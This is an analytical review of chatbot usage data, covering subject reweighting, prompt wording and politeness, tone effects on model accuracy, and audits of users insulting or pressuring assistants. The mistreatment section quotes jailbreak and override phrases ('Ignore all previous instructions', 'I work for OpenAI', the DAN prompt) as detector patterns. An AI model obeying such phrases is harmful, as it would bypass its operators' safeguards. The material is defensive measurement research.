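If a researcher assumes that the conversations of low-activity Copilot users represent ordinary use, they can weight those of WildChat's low-activity users to match. Each subject's weight is its percentage of the Copilot conversations divided by its percentage of the WildChat ones. Creative writing gets 3.5 / 21.6 = 0.16, programming gets 5.1 / 14.5 = 0.35, and all other subjects together get 91.4 / 63.9 = 1.43. Out of 1,000 WildChat conversations, the 216 about creative writing then count as 35, the 145 about programming as 51, and the remaining 639 as 914.

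Suppose that users ask the model to redo its answer in 30% of creative writing conversations, 10% of programming conversations and 5% of the rest. (These rates are invented.) The raw rate in WildChat would be 0.216 × 30% + 0.145 × 10% + 0.639 × 5% = 11.1%. The reweighted rate would be 0.035 × 30% + 0.051 × 10% + 0.914 × 5% = 6.1%. Reweighting to match Copilot's high-activity users instead would give 7.0%, so the researcher also has to decide whose use counts as ordinary.

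Reweighting a log to match ordinary use works only if each category in the log contains the same kinds of conversation as it does in ordinary use. At the start of Hicke and Tomlinson's study, 5.3% of Copilot conversations came from people who only wanted to reach a website and typed something like "facebook". WildChat's users almost never did this, so reweighting WildChat can't reproduce that share. Pornographic conversations pose a similar problem, because Ai2 removed the toxic ones from the open version of WildChat. Among low-activity users, pornographic conversations make up 0.6% of Copilot conversations and 0.4% of WildChat ones. A weight of 1.5 would make the shares match, but only by overcounting the conversations that passed the filter.

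Rare categories also make the results unstable. Each WildChat conversation about travel would count as more than five (3.2 / 0.6), so a few unusual ones could distort an estimate.

Weighting conversations by subject also fails when people behave differently within a category. Copilot's high-activity users completed 19.3 percentage points more of their summarizing tasks than its low-activity users did, according to the model's admittedly shaky labels. Adjusting the number of summarizing tasks would not change that gap. Subject weights also can't correct for differences in manner, such as how politely people phrase the same request.

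Ma and colleagues' figures can be used to test reweighting where the answer is known. In the Australian WildChat conversations, self-expression makes up 40.7% of those unrelated to work and about 1.5% of those related to it. Raising the non-work share from 38.9% to the 62.7% in Signals increases the estimate for self-expression from 16.7% to 26.1%. This makes the estimate much worse, since the figure in Signals is 7.5%. Self-expression is only 11.0% of non-work messages in Signals, and reweighting all of WildChat's non-work conversations equally doesn't correct that difference.

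Weighting conversations by the combination of subject, intent, length and country would probably work better, but only companies know how common each combination is among their users. Researchers can also count each user once instead of counting each conversation, which lowers fiction's share of WildChat. This reduces the influence of a few prolific users but can't account for people who never used WildChat's chatbot.

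### Gaps in the providers' samples

The companies' samples also have gaps, which weakens any claim that they represent ordinary use. Bing Copilot is attached to a search engine, which is probably why some people used it to find websites and so many looked up facts. OpenAI's figures leave out business accounts and Codex, its coding agent, and OpenAI warns that they probably understate business and technical use. The 4.2% for programming is therefore a share of consumer ChatGPT use, not of all use of OpenAI's models.

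Signals also excludes users who opted out of having their messages used for training, users who say they are under 18, deleted conversations, and everything from deactivated or banned accounts. OpenAI doesn't say how large these exclusions are. People probably delete conversations that embarrass them, and those who try hardest to misuse a model are probably more likely to be banned. The exclusions may hardly affect estimates of office work, but they probably make estimated rates of abuse or sexual role-play too low.

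The company also chooses the categories. OpenAI's 24 topics include one for cooking and recipes but none for insults, sexual content or attempts to get around the model's rules. If someone swears at ChatGPT over a broken program, the classifier has to assign the message a topic such as programming or "other". Gupta and colleagues' doubts about what companies disclose apply here, although a fixed list can also leave things out unintentionally.

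Provider analyses also depend on released logs. OpenAI's researchers did not read users' messages, so they tested their classifiers by comparing the labels with human judgements on WildChat. Good results on WildChat don't guarantee good results on ChatGPT, because a label is less precise when its category is rarer, and games and role-play may be rarer on ChatGPT.

We can be most confident where separate datasets agree. Programming accounts for 5.1% of low-activity users' conversations in Copilot and 4.2% of messages in ChatGPT, so a share of around 5% for ordinary consumer use is fairly believable, even though one figure counts conversations and the other counts messages. WildChat's programming share varies with the subset of conversations and the classifier. It is 14.5% for low-activity users in Hicke and Tomlinson's data but 6.1% for Ma and colleagues' Australian conversations. Nobody can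 yet make the same comparison for hostility or jailbreak attempts, because neither OpenAI's categories nor Hicke and Tomlinson's include them.

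## How people phrase requests and how polite they are

OpenAI's categories cover what ChatGPT users ask for, but not how they word it. The largest set of figures on wording comes from Shao and colleagues, who studied roughly 250,000 Claude conversations. Their labels cover how precisely people describe a task, how much is at stake, what goes wrong and how polite people are.

### How much detail people give

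Three scores, each from 1 to 6, describe how a user sets out a task. The first measures precision, from a vague goal (1) to an exact request with explicit criteria for success (6). The second measures splitting, from asking for the whole result at once (1) to asking for many small steps with checkpoints (6). The third measures when the user gives background, from all of it at the start (1) to adding more as the conversation goes on (6).

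Precision averaged 2.74, and the most common score was 2, meaning a general direction with some context. Splitting averaged 2.46, and 41% of conversations got the lowest score. So most people say roughly what they want and leave the rest to Claude. These averages are approximate. The team started with five-point scales and added a sixth point to make the model less likely to choose 3 by default.

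The model rated the stakes by how hard a result would be to undo, who would see it and how much harm an error could do. Thirty-four percent of conversations had no task with clear stakes. Of the rest, 20% were "ephemeral", such as personal notes, 24% were "operational", such as a document for colleagues, 44% were "consequential", and 12% were "high-stakes", such as a contract or a regulatory filing. Shao and colleagues conclude that people bring consequential work to AI "at surprising rates", but the "consequential" label is broad. One of their WildChat examples is a request for a 1,000-word school speech, labeled consequential because the speech is on a sensitive political issue, has an audience and will be graded.

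When the stakes are higher, people mostly have longer conversations with the assistant. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for ephemeral tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, while the scores for precision and splitting rose by only about a fifth. Longer conversations leave more room for detail, which may explain part of the rise in precision.

People took Claude's output without changes in 21% of ephemeral conversations and 13% of high-stakes ones. They substantially reworked it most often in consequential tasks (60%) and less often in high-stakes ones (52%), where more people asked for explanations instead. Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. But asking what a contract clause means before signing is also a form of oversight, so the drop in reworking is weak evidence for that worry.

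### When a conversation goes wrong

Shao and colleagues found friction in 49.7% of conversations. They define it as anything that slows the user's progress, including a misunderstanding, a wrong answer or a round of clarification, so the figure doesn't mean half of all conversations fail. In one WildChat example, a user wanted a comedy script about "NK" and got one about North Korea. The user explained that NK meant the Night King, a character in *Game of Thrones*, and the assistant wrote a new script.

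The model alone caused 38.6% of the friction, mostly because it couldn't do what the user wanted. The user alone caused 19.4%, nearly always by leaving something out. In the other 42.0%, the model misread a request because it was vague. Unclear requests contributed to about three fifths of the cases.

Users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of conversations with friction. In about half, they corrected the model or supplied what was missing, and in 22.3% they reworded the request. Fewer than 1% started again in the same chat, though the data can't show how many opened a new one.

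Friction ended productively in 81.5% of the conversations in which users challenged the model's reasoning and 76.8% of those in which they corrected a factual error. Rewording was more often unproductive. These figures don't prove that challenging the model works better, because a person who can spot a factual error already knows something about the right answer. The definition of "productive" also favours corrections, since it covers any conversation in which the user and Claude work through a difficulty.

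### Habits that settle within a few conversations

People rarely change their wording much from one conversation to the next. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno studied the opening messages of 139,535 WildChat conversations by 7,955 users, from April 2023 to May 2024. They used a version of the data that separates each request's task from its wording. In "Please write a poem about rain", for example, the poem is the task, and "Please" followed by a bare instruction is the wording. They converted each part into an embedding and counted it as a new type if it was far enough from everything the same person had written before.

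Their main analysis covers 2,032 regular users, who had at least 10 conversations over at least 15 days. After *i* conversations, the average number of types was close to:

types of task = 0.645*i* + 0.898

types of wording = 1.004 × ln(*i* + 0.768) + 0.450

People keep finding new uses for the assistant but phrase their requests in the same few ways. After five conversations, they have asked for about four types of task and used two types of wording. After 20, they have asked for about 14 types of task but used only three or four types of wording.

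There is no sign that experience leads people towards one best way to write a prompt. The distance between different users' wording stayed at about 0.156, compared with 0.08 to 0.11 between one person's successive conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson similarly found that individual Copilot users barely changed their habits.

Single words follow the pattern too. Regular users who wrote "please" in any of their first five opening messages used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as priming, in which early and partly random choices shape later ones. Another explanation is that polite people are polite both early and late. The study's statistical model gives each user a baseline tendency to use the word, but whether someone said "please" early on is a fixed fact about that person, so the model can't separate the effect of having said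 it from the disposition that produced it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't support causal claims. An experiment that randomly gave new users different example prompts could test whether early choices shape later ones.

People's wording habits can also loosen when they switch models. After 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their wording differed from their recent habits about as much as it typically varied when people were new to the chatbot. People worded requests for emotional support more distinctively than any other kind of request.

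### Politeness in Claude conversations

Shao and colleagues' classifier gave each conversation one of five politeness labels.

| Label | What the classifier looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Rude | Dismissive, condescending, hostile or demeaning language | 0.9% |
| Blunt | Terse commands or bare requests, with no softening and no acknowledgement of the answers | 81.5% |
| Neutral | A matter-of-fact tone without the usual markers of politeness | 11.6% |
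| Polite | "Please", "thank you", hedging or appreciation | 5.6% |
| Deferential | Excessive politeness or apology | 0.4% |

"Blunt" here describes any bare request, such as "summarize this article", and isn't a criticism. Linguists often explain politeness through "face", the public self-image that people try to protect in themselves and others. A request imposes on someone, so people soften it. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) argues that a chatbot has no face to threaten, so users don't need to be polite to get it to cooperate. On this view, giving Claude a bare command is no ruder than typing a search query.

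The line between blunt and neutral is also unclear, because a request like "summarize this article" is both bare and matter-of-fact. A slight change in the labeling instructions could move many conversations from one label to the other. It is safer to combine the two labels and say that 93.1% of conversations were neither rude nor noticeably polite.

The team checked the classifier on ten WildChat conversations, which is too few to test the rare labels well. If rudeness is as rare in WildChat as in the Claude data, ten random conversations have about a 91% chance (0.991¹⁰) of including no rude ones. The classifier's apparent success on those ten is therefore almost no evidence that it can recognize rudeness.

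Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of the conversations beforehand, which hardly affects the main result. The blunt share before removal must have been between about 77% and 83%. The rude share is much less certain. If every removed conversation had been rude, it would have been nearly 6% instead of 0.9%. That case is extreme, since people can break the policies politely, but it shows that 0.9% is an unreliable estimate of how often people insult or threaten an assistant.

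Giving each conversation a single label also hides changes of tone. Someone might give ten bare commands and then write "thanks", and the classifier's instructions don't specify which should decide the label. So the share of conversations with at least one polite phrase could be well above 6%.

The team also scored attitudes toward AI, but only in the 17,004 conversations (6.8%) that touched on technology's effect on jobs and careers. Of these, 63.3% were moderately or highly optimistic, 34.6% were neutral or mixed, and 2.2% were pessimistic. The scores describe views about work, not warmth toward Claude. The users had also already chosen to use an AI product, and the classifier could infer optimism from tone alone.

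### Why surveys find more politeness

People describe themselves as far more polite than this. In June and July 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, and 43% said they regularly say "please" or "thank you" to AI tools, according to KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*. KnowTechie reports that 18% said they always do so and 17% said they never do. The share who answered "always" or "often" was 31.1% in Denmark, the lowest, 32.3% in the United States, and 55.5% in the United Arab Emirates, the highest, according to Khaleej Times' *'Please, ChatGPT'*.

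Other polls give higher figures, partly because their questions are looser. In Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice*, 67% of British adults who use chatbots said they were "always" or "sometimes" polite. In a Talker Research poll of 2,000 American office workers who use AI, 86% reported saying "please" and "thank you" to it, and 27% reported doing so every time, according to The Conway Daily Sun. But 60% of those workers described themselves as senior leaders, according to Scripps News' *Most office workers say please and thank you to AI*, so the sample doesn't represent office workers well.

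The surveys count people, while Shao and colleagues count conversations. If the politest people use AI less, they could be a large share of users but account for a small share of conversations. But this can't easily explain the whole gap. Suppose YouGov's 18% are polite in every conversation and nobody else ever is. For the 18% to account for only 6% of conversations, everyone else would have to hold more than three times as many conversations each. Many of the others also say they are often polite, which, if true, would require an even larger difference.

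A better explanation is that most polite users are polite only some of the time. In the WildChat data that Zhu and colleagues studied, about 17% of regular users wrote "please" in at least one of their first five opening messages, but these users left it out of 71% of their later ones. Averaged over all regular users, about 7% of later opening messages contained "please". This is close to the Claude result, though it comes from a different product and an earlier period, and counts only the word "please". Someone who remembers often saying "please" to a chatbot may therefore still leave it out of most conversations.

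Politeness also seems to fade during a conversation. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,684 people in which politeness declined faster towards an AI than between humans. It also describes a small study of 25 students, who were more polite to ChatGPT when speaking than when typing. YouGov asked about AI tools in general, which people may have taken to include voice assistants, whereas the Claude data come from a chat website.

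People may also exaggerate how polite they are, and those who answer "always" are the most likely to be exaggerating. A study could measure this directly by comparing people's answers with their donated chat histories.

Counting polite words has its own limits. In *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026) studied 30 people who cooked with help from what looked like an automated assistant but was a person typing the replies. They classed 16 participants as "hyper-efficient" because they mostly wrote things like "next". The politest participant thanked the assistant, praised it and even apologized to it, but never said "please".

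### Whether tone changes the answer

Some people are polite because they expect better answers. In the Ipsos survey, 36% thought politeness makes a helpful output more likely. An expert from a technology training company, quoted in the Scripps News report, says that "please" and "thank you" "aren't superstitions". However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, finds no stable relationship between a user's tone and a model's performance.

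One early result drew attention because it favored rude prompts. In 2025, Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar of Pennsylvania State University found that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of 50 multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite, a difference of two questions. The advantage almost disappeared in *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), a larger test of four models. Over ten runs of 50 questions, GPT-4o scored 82.6% with very rude prompts and 82.2% with very polite ones.

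They also asked models 570 questions from MMLU, a standard test that covers 57 subjects, in seven tones from flattery to threats. The models had to reply with only a letter. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026), they tested the same models on a set of the same size and design, but told the models to reason step by step before answering. The table gives the tones with the lowest and highest accuracy.

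| Model | Letter only: lowest | Letter only: highest | With reasoning: lowest | With reasoning: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3% (threatening) | 81.3% (neutral) | 87.8% (neutral) | 89.0% (rude) |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.2% (threatening) | 82.4% (neutral) | 86.2% (polite) | 87.0% (very rude) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% (neutral) | 90.7% (threatening) | 87.7% (rude) | 90.1% (neutral) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% (flattering) | 73.0% (polite) | 85.3% (rude) | 88.3% (neutral) |

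GPT-4o did best with neutral wording in one experiment and worst with it in the other, while Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the reverse. The large effects, such as the 11-point drop when GPT-5-nano received threats, occurred only when the models couldn't write out their reasoning. Reasoning probably makes answers less sensitive to tone, though the wording of each tone also changed between the experiments.

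Some of the small differences are statistically significant, but mostly this means that they recur when the same model answers the same questions again. The gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the letter-only test is seven or eight questions out of 570, and repeated runs can't show that it would appear on a different set of questions.

Tone had a larger effect on the length of the answers, which varied by 13% to 44% within each model. Length matters because companies charge for output by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. But the rude prompt also told the models to be brief, with the words "Do not waste my time or give any extra text". Three of the four models gave their shortest answers to this prompt, and a polite request for brevity might have shortened them too.

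Elsweiler and colleagues measured the length and content of answers in 18,000 simulated cooking conversations, in which one language model played the user and another the assistant. Users who asked many engaged questions got answers 63% to 89% longer than hyper-efficient users did, but with only 21% to 38% more pieces of information. Rude users got longer answers than polite, engaged ones, with about the same amount of information. People who ask more questions get more information, so the comparison with hyper-efficient users reflects more than manners.

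Mehta and colleagues tested whether the best tone depends on the language. They wrote 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish and gave them to five models. The prompts came in five styles: friendly ("Could you please help me understand"), deferential ("I am sorry to bother you"), a bare command, and two kinds of rudeness, one of them a challenge that began "Seriously? You don't already know". Each model answered every prompt three times, once with no earlier conversation, once after a polite conversation and once after a rude one, for a total of 22,500 answers.

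One study reports that polite prompts improved quality by up to 11%, but averages across the models show no general advantage. In English, bare commands scored 0.628 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.60 for each of the polite styles. In Spanish, all five models scored highest when the user challenged them. In Hindi, deferential prompts had the highest average score, but only Claude and Llama did best with them. The tone of the earlier conversation also affected scores. In English, Llama scored 0.639 after a polite exchange and 0.578 after a rude one.

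Each score is an average of eight automatic measures, such as readability, grammar and how smoothly one sentence follows another, so it doesn't show whether the answers were correct. The readability formula and the grammar checker were designed for English, so the lower scores in Hindi and Spanish may be due more to the tools than to the models. Mehta and colleagues claim that each language has its own best tone, which they attribute to cultural norms, but native speakers would need to judge the answers to test this claim.

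*Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) offers a possible reason why experiments on tone disagree. It examines models that judge whether search results are relevant, and suggests that tone makes a model stricter or more lenient rather than better or worse. DeepSeek was too lenient when prompts were neutral. Both very polite and very rude prompts made it stricter, which brought it closer to the reference judgements. The same shift could have looked like a loss of accuracy if the reference judgements had been more lenient. As in Kumar and Dobariya's experiment, the rude prompts also changed the instructions about how much to explain, so tone may not be the only cause.

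When developers use a model's judgements as training targets, a change in the tone of their prompts could alter what the next model learns. The models' rankings of search results changed much less than their individual judgements did.

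## Insults, threats and pressure directed at the assistant

People insulted chatbots and voice assistants long before ChatGPT. Antonella De Angeli and Sheryl Brahnam published a paper on the subject, "I hate you!", in 2008, and in 2018 Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser examined how conversational systems responded to sexual harassment. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) reports that such studies often found sexist abuse of bots with a feminine persona but relied on small laboratory collections. The 2026 paper audits the 777,453 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contain 1,498,473 user messages.

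Zeng and colleagues separate three kinds of behaviour that people tend to lump together. Directed hostility means insulting or threatening the assistant. Coercion means pressuring it to behave a certain way, such as by falsely claiming authority or ordering it to ignore its rules. Coercion includes most jailbreak attempts, which are messages meant to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. Soliciting harmful content means asking for something like a racist joke, which a user can do politely.

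### Two detectors that rarely agree

The first detector is a list of word patterns in eight categories. In messages longer than 800 characters, it mostly ignores text outside the first 400 and last 200, because long messages often contain pasted text. To measure precision, Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 judge up to 80 flagged messages per category. A flag was correct if the user was speaking to the assistant in their own voice and was doing what the category describes. Quotations, fiction and translation tasks didn't count.

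| Category | What the patterns match | User messages flagged | Precision | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | Swear words | 0.79% | 11.5% | 0.09% |
| Demands | "Just answer the question" | 0.45% | 16.5% | 0.07% |
| Sexual pressure | Requests for sexual stories or role-play | 0.45% | 73.1% | 0.32% |
| Jailbreaks | "Ignore all previous instructions" | 0.43% | 82.4% | 0.35% |
| Insults | "You are useless" | 0.086% | 30.0% | 0.03% |
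| Threats | "Shut up", "I will delete you" | 0.023% | 49.3% | 0.01% |
| Identity hate | Slurs and attacks on groups | 0.010% | 1.3% | Almost 0 |
| False authority | "I work for OpenAI" | 0.002% | 39.1% | Almost 0 |

The last column is roughly the flagged rate multiplied by precision. Profanity was flagged most often, but the patterns match a swear word wherever it occurs, and most of the swearing wasn't aimed at the assistant. The patterns for demands also matched many harmless prompts that asked for a yes or no answer. After correction for precision, jailbreaks and sexual requests account for about three quarters of the total.

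The second detector is OpenAI's moderation tool, whose labels Zheng and colleagues released with the dataset. Four of its eleven labels cover harassment and hate, the closest match to directed hostility. The patterns flagged 31,755 messages, and the tool gave 16,484 messages at least one of these four labels. Only 3,240 messages are in both groups, or 7.2% of the messages that either detector flagged. Agreement between the two detectors was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

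The moderation tool and the patterns disagree because they look for different things. "Ignore all previous instructions" contains nothing toxic for the moderation tool to flag. A request for a racist story is toxic but doesn't insult the assistant, so the patterns miss it. Zeng and colleagues had the model judge 223 messages that only the moderation tool had flagged, and it classed just 18 (8.1%) as aimed at the assistant. Many of the others followed a template that told the assistant to imagine belonging to some group and say something toxic.

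Even among messages that both detectors flagged, only 35.0% were aimed at the assistant. Most of the rest were erotica and role-play full of swearing.

### From 3.00% to 0.90%

The patterns, together with the harassment and hate labels, flag 3.00% of user messages. Zeng and colleagues estimated how many flags are correct by splitting them into three groups and multiplying the size of each group by its precision.

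| Flagged by | Messages | Precision | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |
| Moderation labels only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
| Total | 44,999 | | 13,470 |

Dividing 13,470 by 1,498,473 gives 0.90%. The 39.5% is an average over the eight categories that gives more weight to the common ones. In the judged sample, 207 of 551 labels (37.6%) were correct. However, that sample contained about as many threats as swear words, while among the flags swear words are over thirty times as common as threats.

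Zeng and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.82% to 0.99%, which accounts for sampling error but not for errors in the model's labels. One of the researchers relabelled 107 items without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets matched on 83% to 100% of items, depending on the task. Profanity was the only pattern category in that check. The researcher labelled 9 of 55 flags as correct, and the model labelled 6 as correct. So no person has checked the model's labels for jailbreaks and sexual requests, which affect the total most.

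The 0.90% figure also relies on a broad definition of "mistreatment". Several of the sexual patterns match ordinary requests for erotica, and it is debatable whether such requests mistreat an assistant. Profanity, insults and threats alone make up about 0.13% of messages. Including everything aimed at the assistant that only the moderation tool caught would raise this to about 0.20%, so hostility toward the assistant that the detectors can find occurs in one or two messages per thousand. This is a far better estimate than 0.90% of how often people abuse an assistant, though it depends on small samples.

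The 0.90% is a share of messages, so it does not confirm the 0.9% of Claude conversations that Shao and colleagues' classifier labelled rude. When Zeng and colleagues count every moderation flag, including those for sexual or violent content, at least one detector marks 4.96% of user messages and 6.82% of conversations. These rates describe visitors to a testing site in 2023, and Zeng and colleagues warn against applying them to ordinary products.

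### Cases that neither detector found

To look for missed cases, one of the researchers read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in four (13.8%). About 95% of all messages are unflagged, so if the same share of them contained mistreatment, the detectors would have missed it in roughly 13% of all user messages. Even at the lower end of the 95% interval for that share, 5.5%, they would have missed it in about 5% of all messages, which is several times the corrected rate.

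Neither figure is a good estimate, because the 29 messages came from a few neighbouring parts of the dataset and LMSYS-Chat-1M contains many repeated prompts. All four cases involved solicitation or pressure through role-play, and one was sexually explicit, but none was an insult or a threat. However, 29 messages are too few to show that the detectors rarely miss insults. If one unflagged message in ten contained an insult, a random sample of 29 would have about a 5% chance of including none.

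The true rate could be higher or lower than 0.90%, depending partly on what counts as mistreatment. Excluding requests for erotica would lower the figure, and including every manipulative role-play prompt would raise it considerably. Reading a few thousand randomly chosen unflagged messages would reduce the uncertainty more than further work on the flagged ones.

### Why some models attract more of it

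Zeng and colleagues also compared 24 models by the share of their conversations in which the moderation tool labelled a user's message as harassment or hate. The share ranged from 0.54% for the first version of Claude to 7.21% for FastChat-T5, a small open model. This could mean that bad answers provoke abuse.

To test this, they separated opening messages from those that followed a reply. The flagged share of opening messages varied 36-fold between models, from 0.20% to 7.03%. Among later messages, it varied less than sevenfold, from 0.34% to 2.26%. The lowest rate for opening messages is based on only six flagged messages, and people often reused the same prompts. But even without duplicates, the opening-message rates varied 15-fold.

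A model can't have provoked a message that the user wrote before its first reply, so most of the difference must come from who used each model and what they wanted from it. Some people probably chose less restricted models because they expected those models to comply. The models were also on the site at different times, so changes in who visited may have contributed. The records don't show which conversations took place in the anonymous mode, where the site picked the models at random. With that information, researchers could compare how the same mix of visitors treated different models.

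This comparison is limited evidence about abuse because, by the estimates above, only about 13% of the messages with these moderation labels were aimed at the assistant. The ranking mainly reflects how often people asked each model for toxic text. A ranking based on insults alone might show much smaller differences between models, or a different order.

### Pressure at the start, insults later

Coercion is most common at the start of a conversation. The patterns for jailbreaks, demands and false authority flagged 1.14% of opening messages and 0.53% of second messages, and the rate had risen to 0.74% by the twelfth. This is consistent with people arriving with a prepared prompt to see whether it works. Many of the jailbreak prompts were copies, as the 6,403 flags came from only 2,199 distinct texts. One version of "DAN" (short for "Do Anything Now", a prompt that tells the model to play an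 AI without rules) appeared 191 times. The number of flags is a poor guide to how many people wrote their own jailbreak or thought much about one.

Profanity, insults, threats and hate, by contrast, rose from 0.84% of opening messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages. To check whether this was only because ruder people had longer conversations, Zeng and colleagues looked at just the conversations with at least twelve user messages. The rate still rose, from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth.

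They interpret the rise as growing frustration, which is plausible. But most of the flags in this group are for profanity, and nearly nine in ten of the profanity flags that the model judged were wrong. A long role-play whose characters begin to swear would produce the same rise. The finding about coercion is more reliable because the jailbreak patterns are usually right.

### What follows an apology

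Users were more likely to send a flagged message just after the assistant apologized. Zeng and colleagues examined 721,020 assistant replies, each paired with the user's next message. The patterns flagged 3.16% of the messages that followed an apology and 1.66% of those that followed any other reply.

Statisticians often express such a difference as an odds ratio. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so here the ratio is:

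(0.0316 / 0.9684) ÷ (0.0166 / 0.9834) = 1.93

A ratio of 1 would mean no association. Adjusting for refusals, reply length and position in the conversation lowered the ratio to 1.56. Using the moderation labels instead of the patterns gave a ratio of 2.19. The ratio was above 1 for 20 of the 23 models that Zeng and colleagues could test separately.

Yet models that apologized more often tended to receive less hostility after their replies. Across 24 models, the correlation was −0.47, on a scale from −1 to 1. This can be true even if each model receives hostility more often after its apologies than after its other replies. In an invented example, Model A apologizes in 100 of 1,000 replies, and users are hostile after 6% of its apologies and 3% of its other replies. Model B apologizes in 200 of 1,000 replies, and users are hostile after 2% of its apologies and 1% of its other replies. For both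 models, hostility is twice as likely after an apology, but Model A receives 33 hostile messages (6 + 27) and Model B, which apologizes more, receives only 12 (4 + 8).

In the real data, the more apologetic models were generally those that developers had trained more carefully for conversation. These models probably gave better answers and attracted calmer users, which could explain why they received less hostility even if the apologies had no effect.

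The association within conversations doesn't show that apologies cause hostility either. If an assistant gets the same piece of code wrong three times, the failure may prompt both the assistant's apology and the user's swearing. Hostility can also come first, as when a user insults the assistant, receives an apology and keeps insulting it. The odds that the patterns would flag a message were about 27 times as high if they had flagged the user's previous one. Adjusting for whether the previous message was flagged reduced the apology ratio from 1.56 to 1.25 with the patterns and from 2.19 to 1.64 with the moderation labels.

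Some of the association also comes from the patterns themselves. The patterns for demands include "stop apologizing", which few people write unless the assistant has just apologized. When Zeng and colleagues left out demands, profanity and hate, the ratio rose to 1.69, so this overlap can't explain the whole result. But about nine in ten of the remaining flags are for jailbreaks or sexual requests, so the "hostility" in this version may mostly be people trying again after "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". More than half of the genuine apologies that the model checked came with a refusal or no real answer.

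Zeng and colleagues tried to rule this out by dropping replies that matched their refusal patterns, and the association remained. They found that 76.7% of the matches were correct, but did not measure how many refusals the patterns missed. They also did not test insults and threats separately. They suspect a loop in which training rewards a model for soothing people, so it apologizes instead of fixing the problem and annoys the user further. They say only an experiment could establish this. A developer could randomly remove the apology from some replies, leave everything else the same, and compare what users write next.

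### How assistants respond to repeated abuse

Logs from 2023 can't show how current assistants react when someone keeps insulting them. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in July 2026 with scripted conversations. Each script opened with a harmless request for help with coding, facts, planning or writing. Over the next four messages, the user became frustrated, then insulting, then personally abusive, and stayed so to the end. Each model went through all eight scripts three times in English and three times in Chinese, for a total of 48 conversations.

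Three other language models labelled the replies by majority vote. The main outcome measured was "hard disengagement", a statement that the assistant won't continue, with no offer to resume now or later. A reply that stops work but offers to resume now or later counts as soft withdrawal. The table shows the share of replies to the fifth and final message in each category.

| Model | Hard disengagement | Soft withdrawal | Offered further help | Did some of the work | Objected to the treatment |
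|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 25% | 31% | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 23% | 44% | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27% | 35% | 50% | 33% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 25% | 52% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88% | 100% | 15% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 65% | 100% | 17% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 6% | 83% | 79% | 75% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 29% | 100% | 92% | 75% |

Gemini tended to leave politely without objecting, with replies such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here." Claude Fable 5 nearly always objected and always offered to help later, but it rarely did any of the work in the same reply. The shares in the table imply that at least 54% of GPT-5.5's replies and 67% of Grok 4.5's both objected to the abuse and continued with the task.

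Hard disengagement, in which the model gives up, didn't occur in any of the first three replies. It occurred in 4 of 384 fourth replies and 62 of 384 fifth replies, at about the same rate in English and Chinese. Guey and colleagues also ran a smaller set of conversations in which the user stayed frustrated but never became insulting. Only one of those 64 conversations ended with the model giving up, compared with 11 of 96 abusive ones on the same tasks. This suggests that models respond to insults rather than to annoyance alone, though the messages in the two sets also differed in other ways.

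These percentages are rough because each model had only 48 conversations. Gemini's true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%, and a model that scored zero could have a true rate of up to 7%. The labels for hard disengagement matched human judgements fairly well, but those for soft withdrawal were less reliable. The three judging models were given only the user's last message and the reply to it, so their labels may be wrong about what work remained.

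Five messages of escalating abuse are also an extreme case, since the English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M contain fewer than two user messages on average. Developers can use the test to see how a model behaves under extreme abuse, and the differences between models would matter most to people who lose their temper while they still need help.

### Letting Claude end a conversation

Guey and colleagues studied what models wrote, but a model that writes "I will leave" may still answer the next message. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two models the ability to close a conversation in its consumer chat apps. In *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the company says it is "highly uncertain" whether its models have any moral status, but wants to take precautions that take little effort in case they do, such as letting a model leave a potentially distressing conversation. It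 adds that the feature also has some relevance to alignment and to its safeguards against misuse.

The evidence came from tests before the release of Claude Opus 4. The model showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and what Anthropic calls "apparent distress" when real users sought harmful content. In simulated conversations, it tended to end harmful exchanges when it could. Anthropic's examples include requests for sexual content involving minors and for help with terrorism. This is better evidence of an aversion to such requests than to insults, although Anthropic also mentions persistent abuse. It also doesn't show whether the model feels anything, since training a model to refuse harmful requests could produce all three behaviours even if the model experiences nothing.

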